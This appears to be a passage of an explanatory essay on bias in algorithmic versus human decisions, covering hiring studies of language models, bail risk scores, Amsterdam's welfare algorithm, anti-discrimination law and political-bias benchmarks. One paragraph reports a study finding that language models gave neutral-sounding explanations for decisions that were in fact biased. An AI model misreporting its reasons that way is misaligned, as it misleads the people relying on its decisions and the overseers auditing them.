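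Hiring is the hardest case for the argument that systems inherit bias from their data. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest-style model, favored men and white applicants, as a model that simply copied old stereotypes should. Ten of the other twelve favored women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, and two had no detectable gap between men and women.

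*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and traced such effects to that stage. Post-training favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) likewise found that post-training shifted decisions slightly towards Black and female candidates, and more strongly against people over 40. Even before post-training, Gemma 3 penalised Black candidates and GLM 4 favoured them, although both had learned from large collections of human writing.

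Resnik could fairly call the results for age and disability bulges in the balloon. An average can hide them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes for race and religion, but preferred sentences that followed stereotypes for gender and profession, so their overall score was near zero.

But the hiring results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of premise 3, in which a model inherits whatever prejudice its text contained. Developers changed the direction of the bias, whether or not they meant to. The two models without a gender gap also show that a particular disparity isn't inevitable, although either model may have other disparities. Resnik's argument is most convincing as a warning that nobody can yet be sure which biases remain after post-training.

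### Biases that people do not learn from cases

A commenter on Gelman's post asked what could cause bias in people but not in an algorithm. The question is a good test of premise 5, which says that people learn their judgment from data. They do learn much of it that way, as the admissions tutor did over twenty years.

Bias that comes from a motive is one exception. Suppose an evaluator rejects Mary because he wants the last place for a friend's son. He might do this on his first day, with no past cases to learn from. MatGPT has no friends to favour, but its owners' interests can affect what they train it to do. Stinson's example is YouTube, which designed its recommendations to maximise viewing time and clicks, and so put advertising revenue ahead of what might be better for viewers.

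Some tendencies are also innate. Johnson describes the visual system's assumption that light comes from above as built in. One could count this assumption as learned, through evolution, from our ancestors' experience, but "data" would then include the history of the species, and little would remain of the likeness between the tutor's memories and MatGPT's records.

People can also question the standard they have been using. If the tutor discovers that senior mathematicians refused to supervise women, she can decide, without seeing any new applicants, that her memories of women who dropped out are a poor guide to Mary. A whole society's norms can change just as quickly. Resnik mentions that the pandemic changed the rules about shaking hands within weeks. People stopped because they had heard about a virus, even though their past experience of shaking hands supported continuing.

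News and arguments are data in a loose sense, and a language model can learn from them too. It can also write a good criticism of a norm, but whether it then makes different decisions needs testing. People need the same test, since some, such as Ms. O, make decisions that break their own principles. Still, premise 5 leaves out enough that line 6 should be limited to the claim that people get some of their biases the way machines do.

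### Whether shared bias excuses anyone

If the argument were sound, and tutors and programs both treated people unfairly because of what they had learned, a company might defend its program by saying that people are biased too. Resnik calls this comparison shallow. He says that designers can change a program, and that people have long experience of each other's prejudices. Many Black American parents, for example, teach their children what to expect from the police, but few people have comparable experience with language models.

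The argument also doesn't show how biased each system is, which the company needs to know. If tutors mark women down by five points and a program marks them down by two, both are biased, and both would still be biased if the figures were reversed. Even if the company's program is fairer, women still lose two points, and the company should remove that gap if it can.

Even if every evaluator has some bias, it doesn't follow that nobody could avoid having Mr. T's. Every bathroom scale is slightly wrong, but a customer can still return one that reads 2 kilos too heavy. This also answers Mr. T if he tries the excuse in reverse and asks why the department should take only him off admissions when MatGPT is biased too.

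## Judging people and machines by the same test

A company that wants to know whether its program is fairer than its staff has to measure both on the same decisions. This is difficult because a decision often determines what anyone can find out afterwards.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants. A program would also have released 70, but only 55 people are on both lists. Court records show how those 55 behaved, but not whether the other 15 people on the program's list would have come back for trial, because the judge kept them in jail. This is the selective labels problem again, and it also affects comparisons in hiring and medicine.

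Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records can make the program look better than it is, because the judge may have jailed people for reasons that the records leave out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, mentions expressions of remorse and gang tattoos. If the judge reads such signs well, the people she jailed were riskier than their records suggest.

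Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that a decision involves more than prediction. A judge may pass a long sentence because she thinks the crime deserves it, even if she expects the offender never to commit another, so it would be wrong to count her sentence as a bad forecast.

Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by giving volunteers the same facts a program gets and asking them only for a prediction. The volunteers sometimes match the program and sometimes do worse. But they see a short list of relevant facts, while a real judge has to pick such facts out of police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner.

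### The 2018 bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City's bail records to try to get around these problems. Judges were legally required to base bail decisions on risk, so it was more reasonable than usual to treat the decisions as predictions. Cases were also assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others.

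Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss court. The researchers can let a program choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If six of those 10 had missed court, the remaining 80 would include 12 who missed court, three fewer than under the stricter judge. Every outcome in this calculation is on record.

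This works only for defendants whom some judge was willing to release. For those whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how the defendants would have behaved if released.

In the simulations, the program could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. It could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

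The judges erred systematically by giving too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, perhaps because it reproduced their usual decisions without their variation from case to case.

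Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data, making weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, Rambachan estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether it would be better to let the model decide every case depended on how much one minds jailing harmless people compared with releasing dangerous ones.

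### Courts that use risk scores

Judges who get a risk score are usually free to ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system based on age and criminal history.

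Random selection gives another way around the missing outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without it:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, then arrested again | 140 | 138 |
| Released on a signature, not arrested again | 560 | 582 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would be arrested if released on a signature. If the judge released two fewer of them in the second group, she must have demanded bail from two more. By the same reasoning, she demanded bail from 22 fewer harmless people. She therefore made 24 fewer mistakes with the recommendation, although nobody knows how many mistakes she made in total.

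In the real trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge went against them in about 30 per cent of cases. When they disagreed, the system was usually harsher, and following it automatically would have meant demanding bail from more people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

However, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than random choice. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does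 little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

Overriding an assessment's recommendations can also bring back racial disparities. Between 2021 and 2023, New York City's assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 per cent of people charged with felonies. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that judges agreed in about half of the nonviolent cases and less than a third of the violent ones, and that the judges' decisions widened racial disparities in bail.

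Courts have not seen gains like those in the 2018 simulations. One likely reason is that judges can ignore the scores. Another is that Kleinberg and colleagues tested a complex model built for the purpose, while most courts use simple points systems. The Wisconsin result is evidence against one such system, but it doesn't show that a better model would also do worse than a judge.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

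Amsterdam wanted a program, Smart Check, that would be fairer than the city's own caseworkers, and it tested whether the program was fairer before using it on anyone. Smart Check predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation, which could involve bank statements and home visits. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the project with the city's cooperation and published the story in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

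The model used 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations, so its labels were caseworkers' judgments about which applications were "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective.

For its measure of fairness, the city chose the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people who should not have been flagged. The original model's results show how much the choice mattered:

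| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications were in order, they were 70 per cent more likely. The two results differ because, according to these figures, about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. By the last measure in the table, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken.

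The city tried to correct the model by *reweighting*, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 records from non-Western applicants are labelled worth investigating, compared with 40 of 100 from Western applicants. If each of those 60 counts as five-sixths of a record and each of the other 40 non-Western records counts as one and a quarter, the weighted total is 50 with the label and 50 without. Reversing the weights for Western applicants gives the same totals, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

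In tests, this nearly removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and left parents worse off than other applicants.

The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. Unlike the original model, they were somewhat less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. After the reweighting, the City of Amsterdam stated in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate.

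Between June and August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original problem, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In November 2023 the city announced that it would stop using the model.

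Part of the failure probably came from a cutoff that was too low, because more than half of the training records were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants. The city could have raised the cutoff. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal between groups.

It is also unclear whether the caseworkers would have done better that summer, because the model had replaced them in the pilot and nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The city stopped the program because it had measured disparities in the model's decisions. That left the screening to caseworkers, even though the city had measured disparities in their decisions too.

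### Résumé experiments that disagree

Experiments with invented résumés avoid the missing-outcomes problem, because the researchers don't need to know who would have been good at the job. The method works on programs as well as on employers.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that most newer models favored women. It also tested 14 models for racial bias, using pairs of profiles like those of Kline and colleagues. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white applicants for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants, close to the gap among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3 points, and four had no significant gap.

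The gap can depend on what else the prompt contains. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when models were given a simple task and told not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instruction, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

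But salary estimates favoured men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by between 1 and 3 per cent on average. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used "empathetic". When the researchers used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but of only one in the role of a senior expert.

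These results could all be right. A DeepSeek model favored women by about two points in the interview experiment, and a DeepSeek model, possibly a different version, gave men higher salaries in this one. An employer that used such models for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries than men.

A comparison between two groups also can't show whether a model is raising one or lowering the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included résumés with no name. One model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with none. Another rated an underqualified applicant lower with a name than without one, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white. The direction of the effect varied with both the model and the résumé, so claims that language models are biased against women, or against men, are too general to be useful.

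### People who learn from a biased machine

People who work with a program may start to judge as it does. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with sets of 12 faces. People had half a second to decide whether each set was, on the whole, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but 50 volunteers chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time.

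The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. The volunteers' answers were inconsistent, so the network's best option was often to guess the more common label, as the model with the dark pictures of cooks did. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels but switched 3 per cent of them to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points.

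New volunteers then did the task with the biased network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change their minds. They had chosen "sad" 50 per cent of the time before working with the network. By the last round, 61 per cent of their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad". Volunteers who saw other people's answers instead did not become noticeably more biased.

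The network's answers influenced volunteers less when the researchers told them it was a person, and the share of "sad" answers reached only 55 per cent.

In another experiment, volunteers picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32 per cent of the time. They then briefly saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men, and afterwards picked a white man 38 per cent of the time. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not show this increase.

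Accurate algorithms had the opposite effect. People who estimated the direction of moving dots alongside an accurate algorithm became more accurate when estimating on their own. They also noticed its influence, but underestimated the influence of a biased one.

The tasks were short, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effects last. Judges have been less receptive to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the influence of a sentencing score in Virginia declined over time. Still, a company that relies on staff to catch a program's bias should check whether their own judgments are becoming biased in the same way.

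### Which is easier to correct?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in a 2019 newspaper essay that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had worked on an early study that sent invented résumés to employers, and on the healthcare study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The résumé study took months and couldn't show employers how to change. The healthcare study needed only existing records and suggested a remedy, which was to change the label the algorithm predicted. With Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, he also argued that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect, as long as its owners keep the training data and a record of what they told it to predict.

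This argument partly applies to language models. A researcher can give a model the same résumé thousands of times, changing only a single word, which no employer would tolerate. Asking a model for its reasons is less useful. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions, as Ms. O might.

They had more success by changing the model itself. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction that represented race. As the model processed a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. This method can't be used on a human hiring manager, and using it on a model requires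 access to the model's inner workings, which companies that sell closed models don't usually give their customers.

Secrecy is therefore a serious objection. An algorithm that could be inspected is no easier to correct than a person if nobody inspects it. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts how reporters learned how Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm worked partly because officials sent them key information by accident. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

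Machines also raise a concern about scale, because many employers can use the same program. Suppose ten employers each have a 50 per cent chance of rejecting an applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand if they decide independently, but one in two if they all use the same program. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination was concentrated in a minority of employers, so an applicant could apply elsewhere.

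Uniformity also has advantages. It removes the luck of getting a harsh tutor or a strict judge, and one correction can reach every employer at once. But a mistake can spread just as widely, as might have happened if other cities had copied Amsterdam's reweighted model before the pilot.

### Would ordinary hiring pass?

If people and machines should face the same test, it has to be one that we would accept for people. The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, applies the measures from the COMPAS dispute to an ordinary hiring committee. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee ignores gender and judges 90 per cent of applicants correctly, whether or not they are qualified:

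| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted as qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified but accepted as qualified | 32 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

An experiment with matched résumés would find no bias, because changing an applicant's gender would never change the verdict. Yet the verdict "qualified" means something very different for a man and for a woman, so the committee fails the kind of test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that three plausible claims can't all be true:

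- Miscalibration does not make hiring unfairly biased.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Miscalibration makes sentencing unfairly biased.

He keeps the first claim. Suppose miscalibration were unfair to men. An employer could then give every man five bonus points, and men might still have grounds to complain of bias, because the accepted men could still be more likely to be qualified than the accepted women.

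To defend the second claim, he considers several possible differences between the court and the committee. The court uses an algorithm and the committee doesn't, but if a committee and a computer reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange to call only the computer unfair. Courts also belong to the state, but we judge hiring by public and private employers in the same way. He admits that this doesn't prove the claim, but thinks anyone who sees a relevant difference should have to explain it.

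He rejects the third claim in its general form, but suggests that miscalibration may still be unfair unless it results from different base rates. Here he disagrees with Hedden, who defended calibration as a way of treating people the same whatever their group. But in the hiring example, the committee is miscalibrated because it ignores gender. To become calibrated, it would have to hold women to a higher standard than men with the same application.

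Consistency doesn't justify ProPublica's measure either. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts the philosopher Robert Long's argument that a Black defendant has no complaint based on unequal false positive rates alone, because COMPAS would have given him the same score if he had been white and otherwise the same. He allows in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that perhaps neither measure defines fairness. He also doesn't claim that courts should adjust scores by race, since they have other things to consider, such as preventing crime.

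Long's test also has a weakness, because any system that never sees race will pass it. The healthcare program would have given a Black patient the same score if he had been white with the same medical bills, but in that case he would probably have been less ill. The program can still be faulted under Lippert-Rasmussen's revised principle, because a bad label, rather than a difference in how many people were ill, made its scores miscalibrated for illness.

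## What the word means in law, standards and government policy

Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee ignored gender, but it accepted 194 of the 500 men who applied and only 66 of the 500 women. Suppose an employer replaces the committee with a computer program that makes the same decisions. Whether the program counts as biased, and what the employer must fix, depends on whose rules apply.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

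American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, as Mr. T did when he rejected Mary. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic still excludes more of one group than of another. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

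Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment at work. The Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the job. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

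Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

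A disparity can require an employer to justify its rule, but it isn't unlawful by itself. With the imaginary program, the applicants could point to acceptance rates of 38.8 per cent for men and 13.2 per cent for women. The employer would reply that the job needs experience. The applicants might then propose a skills test that finds equally good workers and accepts more women. If no such test exists and the job does need experience, the employer can keep the program.

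The employer also cannot add points to the women's scores, because that would be disparate treatment of the men. The 1991 law specifically forbids employers to adjust hiring test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race or sex, which rules out one of the main technical methods for equalising error rates.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. According to the National Association of Realtors, the order directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and asks the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides similar state rules. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that the doctrine violates the Constitution because it makes employers rebalance their results by race.

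In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. It reasoned that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has an incentive to decide by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

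According to the Office, a disparity matters only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate. It says courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job, and that an employer should need only a reasonable business purpose to defend them. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would serve the employer just as well without costing more.

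This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the Supreme Court struck down intelligence tests and high-school requirements in that case, and the Office would presume that both are job-related. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

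A learning algorithm can settle on a proxy feature that nobody chose or noticed, so a search for hidden intentions in a learned program may find none, however large the disparity. The Office does accept, however, that refusing an equally effective alternative can be a sign of intent. An employer might therefore still be liable if it learned that it could shrink a gap, without any loss, by changing the label its program learns to predict, and refused.

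Supporters of the change think it will let employers hire on ability. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, praises the opinion for gutting "the primary legal weapon" behind diversity quotas. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a critic of the change, accuses the president of misunderstanding the law and objects that his order pushes agencies to drop existing cases. Critics can also point out that the second step of a claim already protects an employer with a good reason for its rule. But proving a good reason in court is expensive, and some employers may adjust their numbers to avoid a lawsuit, which worries the Office.

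The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

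Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer with offices in several states may therefore have to justify a disparity that federal officials would ignore.

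### The Workday case

Derek Mobley is African American, is over 40 and has a disability. He says he was turned down for scores of jobs after applying through Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He and three other plaintiffs allege that its tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

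One of their claims is that the software can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs call these "commonly correlated" with conditions such as cancer and asthma.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, go through her order point by point:

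- The claims under California's discrimination law can go ahead, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California.
- The claim about signs of illness can also go ahead.
- Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it. She did not consider whether it was true.
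- She also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for the way it hires its own staff.

The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that the plaintiffs have won only the right to argue their claims. This does not decide whether the software discriminates.

Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". If true, this would be a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but not to one of disparate impact, since Dr. R also looked only at qualifications when he rejected Mary. Workday also said that it tests its tools for harm to protected groups, which is more relevant to disparate impact, provided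 the tests are sound.

The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to proceed together. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them, which the same evidence could settle for everyone. More than 15,000 people have joined.

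In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split them up again, and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes that might include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. One compares a résumé with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Mills says the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

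The point about the three features matters for any repair, even though Workday has an interest in making the system look too varied for a single lawsuit. If gaps in employment caused the disparity, Workday might have to drop or justify that signal in whichever feature uses it. A general finding that "Workday's AI is biased" would not identify the feature.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives "bias" a much simpler meaning. Since July 2023, employers who rely on software to screen candidates in the city have had to commission a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates

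impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

For the imaginary program, the women's ratio is 13.2 / 38.8 = 0.34. The employer would have to publish this figure and notify candidates that it uses the program, but the city wouldn't make the employer change anything, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines, however, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact.

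A ratio can't show why two groups differ. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the ratio for applicants with Black names was 23.0 / 25.1 = 0.92, above four-fifths, even though employers treated the two groups differently. The imaginary program doesn't use gender, but its ratio is 0.34.

When a program gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 490/510, or 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

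The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not test two of the main allegations against Workday.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a study published in 2024 and found only 18 reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to need an audit.

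The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

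### Where NIST and the European Union look for bias

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts bias by source into three categories in its 2022 guidance on AI bias. The imaginary program could have all three. *Systemic bias* comes from the way institutions work, such as the past discrimination that kept women from getting experience. *Statistical and computational bias* comes from errors such as an unrepresentative sample, which could happen if the developers used records from only one region. *Human bias* covers systematic errors in people's thinking. For example, recruiters might trust the program so much that they stop reading applications.

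NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks states that systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive biases can all occur without prejudice or any intention to discriminate. One federal agency may therefore find systemic bias in a program that does not violate Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it.

An employer that followed NIST's guidance would look well beyond the program's code. It might train recruiters to question the scores, or reconsider how much experience the job needs. But the guidance is voluntary, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

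The European Union's AI Act covers biases based on their likely consequences, not their source. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include most hiring software, to examine their data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties apply especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the feedback loop that Allhutter and colleagues feared in Austria.

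The Act does not define bias or set a required ratio. It also uses the word in another sense when it requires that the people overseeing a system be made aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Under the Act, the developer of the imaginary program would have to notice that few women in its records have experience and assess whether this is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. It might not be if an employer could justify the experience requirement under European law. Otherwise, the developer would have to address the problem, perhaps by choosing a different label. The Act allows developers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

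These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### The "Unbiased AI Principles"

In July 2025, Trump signed another executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which judges whether AI is unbiased mainly by its truthfulness and political neutrality rather than by selection rates. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.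 The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

Its examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings when it drew them. A developer who had instructed a model to diversify all pictures of people would have to remove the instruction or limit it to suitable requests. This is nearly the opposite of what Google did when it raised the share of women in its image results for "CEO".

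Supporters argue that agencies need reliable answers and shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to a political agenda. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, see the order as an attempt to use government contracts to control models' output, and fear that companies will abandon work on reducing harmful biases. The order also weakens its claim to neutrality by singling out a dogma associated with one side of American politics.

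### How companies measure political bias

Neither principle comes with a measurement, but two of the largest developers have since published their own. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model graded each answer for five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
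- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- inflaming the user's political language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for political bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all conversations, most of them not about politics, so it doesn't measure how often the model is biased when people ask about politics.

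Anthropic's test, published the following month, works more like an experiment with matched résumés. It gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending the Democratic approach to healthcare and another for an essay defending the Republican approach. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

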